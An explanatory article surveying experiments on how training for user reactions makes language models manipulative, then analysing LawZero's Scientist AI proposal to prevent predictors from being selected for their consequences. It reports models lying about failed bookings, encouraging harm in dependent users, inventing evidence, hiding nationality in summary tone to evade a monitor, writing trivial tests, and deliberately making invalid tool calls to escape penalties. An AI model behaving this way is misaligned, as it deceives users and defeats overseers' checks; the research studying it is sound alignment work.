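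Companies often compare models in a similar way, giving each version to a different group of users and keeping the one with the best results. A version that makes its own users more predictable improves its score. Suppose ten newspapers in ten towns each forecast runs on a local bank like the first one, and their owner repeatedly replaces the forecasters that have the highest losses with copies of those that have the lowest. Even if each forecaster trained with a stop-gradient, the owner's choices would favour forecasts closer to 0, the performative optimum. LawZero's proposal rules out this kind of selection.

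## What do experiments on language models show?

The owner of the ten newspapers could restore an incentive that was missing from each forecaster's gradient. Developers of language models make similar choices when they reward responses for people's reactions and release the versions that users like best. Several experiments have trained language models this way, and their results help separate three possible causes of learned manipulation: the loss, the dependence of the training data on the policy, and selection by outcome (keeping or reinforcing outputs according to what happened after they took effect).

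### What counts as the state

For a language model, the state can include more than the prompt and the tokens so far. A model that uses tools changes things outside the conversation. For example, a workshop assistant that edits the repair log will later read its own edits. The beliefs of whoever grades the work are also part of the state, like the foreman's mood in the flattery example. If the assistant tells the foreman that it has ordered a new bearing, the rating depends on whether the foreman believes it.

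Developers usually draw training prompts from a set they collected beforehand, so the model's responses in one episode don't change the prompt that starts the next. A user whom the model flatters might ask easier questions the next day, but those questions are not in the set. Influencing a user can therefore increase the model's reward only within an episode, unless the developer retrains the model on conversations with live users.

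A model can learn to game its reward even when each episode is a single response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of human judges, in two kinds of reinforcement learning. In single-turn training, the policy wrote one response to a conversation history from a dataset. In multi-turn training, it talked with a simulated user, so its earlier replies shaped the later states. In both, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. The policy also learned some of the same tricks in both, such as asking several questions in one reply. This gaming therefore didn't require policy-dependent conversations, but the policy was exploiting a fixed network rather than a person whose beliefs could change.

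### Simulated users with exploitable reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-tuned chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses with a label of good or bad. After each update, the new chatbot held new conversations, which supplied the data for the next update. In all four tasks, the simulated users gave some harmful behaviour high ratings:

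| Task | Turns | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage the desire |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip | 2 | No mention of a failed booking | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users did it |

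The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the advice task, the chatbot's reply affects what the user does, which affects a later rating, so the task rewards influence over time. The one-turn tasks have no later turn, so the chatbot only has to learn which replies users already like.

In another version of the therapy task, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. The direct term helps to explain this, because prompts that describe dependent users are different states from prompts that describe independent ones, so the model can raise its score with one group without lowering it with the other. Having few dependent users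 should mainly slow the learning. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each update. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

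The results point to selection by outcome as a cause. Preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate its own best outputs, gave similar results, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered little. The experiments can't show whether fresh data mattered, because the researchers collected new conversations in every round. They also built the exploitable reactions into the simulated users and tested no real users. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on one or two turns, so the study is weak evidence about long-term manipulation.

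### Rewarding a change of belief

Later work directly rewarded a model for changing a listener's belief. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. One language model acted as prosecutor and sent three messages to another model acting as juror. The juror reported its probability of convicting after each message, and the prosecutor's reward was the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims.

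In one experiment, two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained as prosecutors for 100 steps of GRPO. Before training, they moved a juror who started at 10 percent to 59 and 47 percent on average. After training, both moved the juror to 96 percent. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also made more invented claims in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

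In 8,800 games, the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief included inventing facts, misrepresenting evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, also had a positive association, and the reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognizing invented claims as false, even outside the conversation, so not all the inventions were deliberate lies.

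Wei and colleagues then changed the loss and the reward in separate runs. With an extra supervised loss, the prosecutors learned to recognize invented claims almost perfectly, but they used nearly as many misleading or coercive strategies as before. A penalty of 0.3 in the reward for each such strategy reduced their use by 57 and 55 percent in the two prosecutors after 200 steps, although the prosecutors' effect on the juror's belief grew by only 27 and 26 percent. Fine-tuning on honest demonstrations before reinforcement learning also helped at first, but the benefit faded when the reward depended only on the juror's belief.

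These comparisons suggest that selection by outcome matters more than the loss, because changing what the reward counted had the larger effect. They don't test whether it matters that the data depend on the policy, since the prosecutors always trained on their own games. The penalty changed only which methods of influencing the juror were rewarded, so the incentive to influence the juror remained. The same model played the juror and judged the strategies, and the study included no human jurors.

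Rewarding progress during a conversation doesn't weaken this incentive if the reward still measures influence. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probed a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation and used the changes as rewards. This produced more persuasive models than rewarding only the final outcome.

### Supervised training on winning messages

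El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that language models wrote more falsehoods after purely supervised training, with no policy gradient. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social-media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model for one pass on the versions that the majority preferred, using the loss −log π_θ(winner | item). Another method added a loss for predicting the audience's comments. Both losses are ordinary supervised likelihood losses.

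The table gives the percentage of messages in which a judge model found each problem:

| Problem | Qwen: before | Winners only | Winners and comments | Llama: before | Winners only | Winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
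| Harmful encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Eighteen of the twenty changes are increases, but many involve few messages. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from about 9 to 15 out of 1,024. The messages did become more persuasive to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent).

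Harm did not reliably increase with win rate. Training on winners alone raised Qwen's win rate in sales by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic profiles instead of biographies, the average gains in win rate were mostly larger, but only 13 of the 20 measures of harm increased.

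Choosing between two versions also limits how much selection can increase disinformation. If a share f of posts contains disinformation, at most 1 − (1 − f)² of the winners contain it, even if the audience always prefers those posts. For Qwen's social-media posts, this limit is 3.3 percent, but the trained models reached 3.97 and 4.79 percent. Copying the winners' proportions can't explain the whole increase, so chance or some other effect of fine-tuning must have contributed. Fine-tuning a model on randomly chosen versions of its own messages would help to measure that other effect, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the original models and with each other.

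This control matters because models can become more harmful without selection by outcome. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two 14-billion-parameter models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests. In each round of distillation, the same model served as teacher and student, but only the teacher saw a short cue such as "Excellent". The updated student then became the next teacher. The updates used no reward or user reaction.

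Training the student on the teacher's text raised its compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4. Training it on its own text raised compliance to between 47 and 57 percent. On-policy data was therefore associated with less drift, but the two versions also used opposite directions of the KL divergence. The researchers reported the checkpoints with the most harmful validation scores, so these figures are close to the worst case.

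El and Zou's results still show that harmful messages can increase without a policy-gradient loss or continually refreshed data. Selection by outcome is a plausible cause, but how much of the increase it explains is unknown without the random control.

### Removing credit for later steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a form of reinforcement learning in which each step is reinforced only by its own reward, not by later ones. In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for the tests its program passed. It learned to write trivial tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, because its program could pass them more easily, but not under MONA.

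MONA keeps the direct term of the policy gradient and drops the distribution term between steps, as in the case of the learner that stopped nudging. An overseer can restore some foresight by adding approval to the reward when a step looks useful for later ones. The approval must come from the overseer's own judgement of the step, not from watching what the step led to.

In another task, the model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than identical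 finances of a Welsh applicant, and used the difference to decide. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a different kind of approval, in which a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary and the result became the summary's reward. The update still gave no credit for later steps, but the hidden signals returned because the outcome was now part of the immediate reward. This is the clearest evidence in these studies for selection by outcome. In both the ordinary and the MONA runs, the model's first step determined what it saw in the second, so policy-dependent data alone did not produce the behaviour.

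MONA's cost depends on how one measures performance:

- In the programming task, it earned less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the model had not written.
- In the loan task, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, while the ordinary learner scored higher by using it.
- In a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, very noisy approval left a one-step learner unable to do the task. A longer horizon helped, but an even longer one led the agent to block the camera.

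Agents trained with MONA also can't discover useful strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the approval in the grid world with a learned version and found that agents learned too little with a small training budget. It remains unclear whether more training would restore their performance or bring back the cheating. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it would not have stopped the chatbot from cheating in the one-turn therapy task.

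### Training on live users

The company Cursor trains its code-editing models on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

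0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show nothing when p is below 25 percent. The state is the customer's code, which changes when the customer accepts a suggestion. The policy gradient needs data from the current policy, so Cursor releases each new version and collects its data in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and customers accepted a 28 percent higher share of them.

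Cursor also applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They also found that Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. The training program originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make such calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail. Penalties for failure made valid calls less likely, which made invalid calls more likely because they were never penalized. The policy thus improved its score by changing which of its attempts became training data, not by influencing customers. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

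Live training also creates a longer feedback loop. A programmer who comes to rely on the suggestions may accept more of them next week, which changes the data for later versions. A single update doesn't credit the earlier suggestions for this change, but selection between whole versions could, as in the toy experiments with population-based training.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart emoji from users. They sampled four responses at a time and updated the chatbot on the best one, alongside separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. In tests with real users, a low weight on the predicted hearts increased actual hearts by 9.7 percent. Tripling the weight increased them by 28 percent but reduced helpfulness further. Over-optimizing for hearts also led to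 repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The chatbot learned from predicted reactions rather than new ones, but the reward model had learned from people's recorded reactions to earlier responses. The researchers also recommend using the reward model to help decide which versions to release, which would add selection between whole models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both kinds of selection in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then released the model partly because users in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to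 too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Some newer methods learn from users without a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses self-distillation to move a model towards what it would have written if it had already seen the user's next message. In tests on logged conversations, this improved instruction following. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes continually updating a model with experience from deployment. A user's next message depends partly on the model's response, so these methods can also train a model on the consequences of its responses, even without an explicit reward.

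### The missing comparison

None of the controlled experiments varied the loss, the source of the training text and the selection rule independently:

| Study | Change in the loss | Change in the source of the text | Change in what the training selected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | KTO or expert iteration, in preliminary runs | None | Removal of harmful conversations |
| *Evolving Penalties* | None | Stored histories or simulated conversations | Extra penalties, in separate runs |
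| Wei and colleagues | Extra loss for recognizing inventions | None | Penalty for misleading or coercive strategies |
| El and Zou | Extra loss for predicting comments | None | Two different audiences |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Direction of the KL divergence | Teacher's or student's text | None |
| Farquhar and colleagues | None | None | Whether later outcomes counted towards earlier steps |

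El and Zou's sales task could be used for a fuller test. Researchers could train with either cross-entropy or a policy gradient, on messages from either the original model or the latest version. In each of these four setups, they could reinforce messages that the audience preferred, messages that passed a fact check, or messages chosen at random. If false claims increased only when the audience chose, regardless of the loss and the source of the messages, that would be strong evidence that selection by outcome causes the increase. If they increased just as much when messages were chosen at random, drift from training on the model's own text would be the better explanation.

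## Can training be designed so that consequences never select the predictor?

In several of the language-model experiments, manipulation increased when training kept the outputs people reacted to well. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, wants to design training without this kind of selection. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the plan as a way to get honest predictions from a system that pursues no goals of its own. The planned system, Scientist AI, would be built around a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true.

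LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who wants to make a correct forecast, and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. LawZero tries to make sure that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts on the world. It doesn't try to prevent those effects, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answers.

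### A fixed target

Bengio and colleagues start with a prior P_0, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to the causal mechanisms that might govern them. The dataset D_n contains n records and does not change during training. Together they determine the Bayesian posterior P_n(y|x), the probability of statement y given statement x and all the records. The Predictor Q should approximate this posterior, so the training objective J has to satisfy

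J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Ordinary cross-entropy creates a different incentive, because even a perfect workshop forecaster would have had a lower loss if the machine had been maintained less. J measures only the distance from the posterior, so its minimum is zero no matter how unpredictable the world is. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior over everything people can state in ordinary language. A real program would have to use a loss it can compute from the records, and the paper does not give a formula for one.

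The posterior target also changes what a model learns from a frozen dataset. The frozen batch of nudge episodes trained a policy to nudge, because the surrogate objective made actions with high returns more likely. The Predictor should treat the same records as evidence about what nudging leads to, and learn that the return is 0.8 after a nudge and 0.5 otherwise. These predictions are correct whether or not anyone wants a high return.

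### Released forecasts as interventions

A forecaster that models the world also has to model the effects of its own forecasts. The design therefore includes the released forecast as a variable, written Q̃, and trains the Predictor on questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the system releases 0.9?" In symbols, this is Q(run | do(Q̃ = 0.9)). The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that something outside the model sets the variable.

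Setting a forecast is different from observing one. If a careful newspaper prints 0.9, that is evidence that the bank was already weak. If someone instead sets the printed number to 0.9, depositors may panic, but the bank's earlier accounts do not change. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention on Q̃ change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future.

The chance of a run on the first bank is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p, so the correct answer is 0.65 when the released forecast is 0.9 and 0.2 when it is 0. The question supplies the released forecast, so the Predictor learns the whole reaction curve without choosing a point on it. If the loss for the question about 0.9 is (Q − 0.65)², for example, its gradient contains only the direct term. The design also uses released predictions in simulated chains of events, where it blocks any training signal from flowing back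 through Q̃ into Q.

The correct answers to train on are hard to find, because a newspaper that printed 0.4 never observes what would have happened if it had printed 0.9. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe answering such counterfactual questions accurately as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. It is unknown whether a network would generalize from these situations to the behavior of depositors.

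### What the ban covers

A separate requirement forbids selection by outcome. Nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice between saved versions of the network may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers three kinds of consequences:

| Kind of consequence | Something the ban excludes |
|---|---|
| Realized | Copying the newspaper forecasters with the lowest losses after publication |
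| Predicted | Approving a model's step because it looks useful for later steps, as MONA's overseer may do |
| Desired | A bonus for forecasts that would calm depositors |

As the last row shows, developers are not allowed to train the Predictor to prevent bank runs, even if their intentions are good. They may train it to answer questions about what would prevent a bank run, and they may choose between saved versions using measures calculated on the fixed dataset, such as J or calibration.

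### Keeping forecasts from choosing explanations

Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build such an objective. They divide the Predictor's outputs into Q_past, which covers the records and whatever explains them, and Q_future, which covers later events, including the effects of released predictions. The objective is then

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)),

where sg is a stop-gradient. The records shape the explanations, and the explanations shape the forecasts, but the loss on the forecasts can't change the explanations.

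Suppose the records support two accounts of a bank's depositors equally well. A run has a probability of 0.5 under one and 0.9 under the other, so the model should forecast 0.7. If the future part of the loss is the expected cross-entropy according to the model's own beliefs, that part is 0.61 for this forecast but 0.33 if the model believes the second account completely. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the future loss by moving the model towards the second account, which makes the future more predictable, even though the evidence does not favour it.

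The split also assumes that every future event follows the same mechanism as some past variable. The paper presents this construction as sufficient to satisfy the ban on selection by consequences, but does not analyse whether it meets the formal version of that ban.

### Consequence invariance

The ban depends on why a training signal favours a predictor, which is hard to express mathematically, so the formal version uses a symmetry instead. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin after the Predictor's release, swapping heads and tails in every possible future leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A training process that is indifferent to consequences should treat the original and swapped futures alike, while one that rewards heads would not.

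In general, let σ be an invertible map from possible worlds to possible worlds. It must leave everything in the past unchanged, and it must preserve the prior, so that P_0(σE) = P_0(E) for every event E. Applying σ to a predictor gives another predictor, which answers each question as the original answers the shuffled question:

(σQ)(y|x) = Q(σy|σx).

Consequence invariance then has three versions, each of which must hold for every such σ:

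- A predictor is invariant if σQ = Q.
- An objective is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q).
- A training process is invariant if an update from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as an update from σQ to σQ′.

Bengio and colleagues require the last two. They can't require every intermediate predictor to be invariant, because a randomly initialized network makes lopsided errors, such as giving heads a probability of 0.6.

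The posterior itself is invariant, and the proof is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

P_n(σy|σx) = P_0(σy ∧ σx ∧ D_n) / P_0(σx ∧ D_n),

where ∧ means "and". The dataset belongs to the past, so σD_n = D_n, and the right-hand side equals

P_0(σ(y ∧ x ∧ D_n)) / P_0(σ(x ∧ D_n)).

Since σ preserves the prior, removing σ changes neither probability. This leaves P_0(y ∧ x ∧ D_n) / P_0(x ∧ D_n), which is P_n(y|x). Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a predictor that always predicts 0.5 is also invariant.

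A reward for heads fails the test J(σQ) = J(Q). Suppose releasing a predictor Q makes heads more likely, and releasing its mirror image σQ makes tails more likely by the same amount. Even if the two are equally accurate, a bonus for heads gives them different scores.

According to the paper, an objective satisfies the requirement automatically if it averages losses over questions and gives each question and its shuffled version equal weight. This is plausible for the objective but less clear for the updates gradient descent makes to the connection weights, because a network may learn one statement more easily than its mirror image even if the loss treats them equally.

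### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast, except that it can't go below 0.25 or above 0.75. Any forecast within this range is therefore correct once released, so a forecaster could steer the marker without making a false forecast.

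The symmetry here is a mirror that swaps left and right, along with the underlying random bits and the released forecasts. If z is the marker's position, an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Any push to the right at +3 therefore requires an equal push to the left at −3. This rules out steering towards +5, which requires a push to the right at both places. It does not rule out steering towards 0:

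| Position | Forecast of a step right when steering towards +5 | Forecast of a step right when steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| +3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1.5, not invariant | 1, invariant |

The paper states that the symmetry gives no protection to a target at its centre. The remaining influence can be large. If the forecasts always push towards 0 as strongly as possible, the marker's long-run average distance from 0 is 1 place. Without steering, its average distance after 100 steps would be about 8 places.

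The mirror test also fails to detect a reward for making the walk predictable. Suppose an objective scores released forecasts by their squared error on the steps that follow. The expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 but 0.1875 for forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75, so predictors score better when their forecasts push the walk strongly in either direction. A predictor and its mirror image get the same score, so the objective passes the test. Yet it rewards predictors for realized consequences, which the verbal ban forbids. The formal definition requires invariance under every permitted symmetry, and this objective might fail under another one. The paper argues that the formal requirement excludes rewards for one outcome over another that is equally likely under the prior, but leaves open exactly how that requirement relates to the verbal ban.

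In another version of the example, the positions form a circle and a random offset decides where the marker starts. Rotations are then symmetries too, so an invariant predictor can't distinguish one position from another and can't steer towards any of them. The strength of the protection thus depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the language of the Predictor's questions can express them.

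Real events may have few useful symmetries. Once the newspaper has printed 0.4 for the first bank, the chance of a run is 40 percent. Suppose a run happens if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.4. Swapping the numbers below 0.4 with those between 0.4 and 0.8 preserves the prior. But it turns "there is a run" into "the random number lies between 0.4 and 0.8", which no ordinary statement about the bank expresses, so the symmetry does not constrain the forecast.

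Consequence invariance is also hard to test from behaviour. To demonstrate a violation, a tester has to find a symmetry that moves the relevant events, and must know the prior to confirm that it is a symmetry. If the prior is uneven, an invariant predictor will be uneven in the same way.

### Who chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts?

Knowing the reaction curve does not determine which forecast to release. LawZero gives this decision to the Scaffold, ordinary software around the Predictor whose criteria people can read and audit. It looks for a fixed point of the Predictor's own answers:

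q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y|x) = q)).

For the bank with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the Scaffold may release 0.1 because that forecast makes a run least likely. It still chooses a forecast based on its consequences, but it does so by an explicit rule rather than one hidden in the network's weights.

The Scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a harm the designers have named. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work, but a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The system then returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

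Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to leaving any choice between fixed points, because any rule for selecting one is a form of discretion that a capable system could learn to exploit. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a mathematical rule that ignores consequences. The rule takes the smallest set that exactly matches the reactions to all its subsets, including the reaction to no answer.

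If answers must be intervals and readers react steadily enough, this set runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. Suppose the bank-run example has three fixed points, and the probability of a run is 0.3 when the newspaper prints nothing. Repeated forecasting would then lead to the fixed point at 0.1, so the interval is 0.1 to 0.3. If the probability without a forecast is 0.7, repeated forecasting would lead to the fixed point at 0.9, and the interval is 0.7 to 0.9.

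In the second case, LawZero's Scaffold could instead print 0.1, making a run much less likely. Heitzig's rule removes the discretion to steer the bank towards a run, but also to steer it away from one. Someone must still choose the rule, since he also describes a variant that includes every fixed point. Heitzig offers his construction as a complement to Scientist AI and notes that the Scaffold releases a single output, whereas his rule gives a set.

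### Training again on later data

The dataset D_n stays fixed during one training run, but a later run may use a larger dataset that includes what happened after earlier model releases. Earlier predictions then shape later training data, much as a policy shapes its data in reinforcement learning.

This does not by itself bring back the incentive. The earlier predictor's training is over, so no update to it depends on those outcomes. The later predictor learns from them as evidence, and the minimum of J is still zero whatever they show. If the records include the released forecasts, the later predictor can separate the forecasts' effects from other causes by comparing what followed different forecasts. Without the forecasts, the outcomes would look like facts about the bank alone.

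Past releases still determine which evidence exists. If the newspaper always prints 0.1 for a bank with several fixed points, later datasets contain nothing about the reaction to 0.9.

The larger risk is selection between training runs. Suppose LawZero released predictors from two designs and built the next generation from the one whose forecasts came true more often. In the random walk, all forecasts between 0.25 and 0.75 are accurate, but those that push the outcome harder would have lower squared error. Each run could satisfy every formal requirement while the choice between runs selected for influence, as population-based training did with its populations of learners. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes should not affect which future Predictors are selected. But their formal requirements apply to a single training process, so LawZero would have to extend the rule to its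 own decisions about designs, settings and data.

### When a classifier becomes a player

Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say a classifier trained by log-likelihood is not goal-directed, but one with double weight on one class does have a preference. A preference in this sense doesn't require an incentive to influence outcomes. For example, with double weight on breakdowns, the best forecast for an unmaintained machine is 1.4/1.7 = 0.82 instead of 0.7. The model exaggerates the risk, but if it learns from the old log, it still gains nothing when a machine breaks.

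Critics have used the chess example to argue against the proposal. An engineer could train a classifier to rate chess moves, then write a short program that always plays the move with the highest rating. The combination plays chess, although the classifier itself is unchanged. On this view, a predictor differs from an agent only in how people use its outputs.

If the program plays the lowest-rated move instead of the highest, the classifier still gives ratings that match its fixed labels, and the program loses. A network trained on the results of games played this way would learn to give its best moves the lowest ratings, and the program would keep winning, because this training adapts the ratings to how the program uses them.

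The combination can still be dangerous. A program that searches through millions of plans for the one with the highest predicted success is optimizing over outcomes, and will tend to find plans that the predictor overrates. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and their argument does not cover the safety of such systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Showing this would require a further argument about the software that turns predictions into actions.

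### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Another objection is that passive data often can't reveal causes. Suppose a foreman maintains only machines that rattle and doesn't record the noise in the log. Maintained machines break down in 60 percent of weeks and the others in 30 percent. Maintenance might cause breakdowns, or the foreman might be choosing the machines already in the worst condition. More weeks of the same log can't settle this, but tossing a coin to decide which machines to maintain would.

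Scientist AI can learn from experiments people have done, since its dataset should include medical studies and replicated measurements. It also rules out causes that come after their effects. Where the evidence still fits several causal models, the posterior divides its probability between them, and the Predictor's output should reflect that uncertainty. But the accuracy argument assumes that the dataset eventually reveals as much about the causal structure as the observable facts could.

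New experiments require someone to act. Bengio and colleagues assign that role to people or to the Scaffold, which may also search databases or run code. A learned component may choose these actions, but only to reduce the error of the prediction, and the choice must not train the Predictor to influence the world. If the Predictor learned from the consequences of its own experiments, their safety argument would no longer cover it.

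This restriction may make the system learn more slowly than a competitor that experiments freely. Wiblin reports a related criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match.

### Goals that training never rewarded

These requirements all concern what training rewards, so a trained network could still have a goal that no reward favoured. LawZero's wording has become more careful on this point. In an earlier version of the paper's introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, whereas in the version dated 14 July 2026 they wrote that it "is given no stake".

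Imitation is one source of such goals. People write to persuade, flatter and protect themselves, so a language model that learns to continue their texts may reproduce this behaviour, even if it trains on a fixed dataset with ordinary cross-entropy. LawZero addresses this with *contextualization*, which separates facts from records of what people said. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act. For example, the record "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward" is true even though the claim it reports is false.

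Whether the claim is true then becomes a hidden variable that the Predictor must infer. A helper model called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could explain a record, and these must always include the statement that the claim is true. A thousand texts that call the Earth flat should mainly teach the Predictor about the people who write them. Users would ask questions in the factual form, so the answer should reflect the evidence rather than what a person would probably say.

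A Predictor trained on contextualized data still learns how people with goals write. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary next-word predictions can be recovered from an accurate Predictor by asking about all the statements that begin in a given way. A program that sampled text from those predictions would recreate something like an ordinary language model, including its imitation of human goals. The protection therefore depends on the Predictor keeping questions about what someone would write separate from questions about what is true.

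The paper treats that separation as an assumption to test. Most facts in medicine or politics would appear in the Predictor's training data only as people's statements about them, so the data would include few confirmed factual statements from those fields. The paper also describes what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

Misleading answers could also come from an inner optimizer, a process inside the trained network that searches for outputs that serve some goal of its own. It might predict accurately during training because doing so serves that goal, then give misleading answers when they would matter most. Never rewarding consequences does not directly rule this out, since the network's answers during training could still match the posterior closely.

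Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the randomly initialized network at the start of training nor the posterior at the end is agentic, because neither has coherent goals. The danger is that the predictor acquires a goal between these two points. Bengio had already argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) that agentic predictors fill only an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Fornasiere and colleagues develop this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

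### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The bound starts with a harmful event H that the designers have named. A predictor is dangerous if running the guarded system with it would raise the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a chosen limit compared with always withholding predictions. To cause such harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk of releasing many of its predictions, because the guardrail relies on its risk estimates.

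Predictors with about the same value of J form a *loss band*. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialized. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. Then at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

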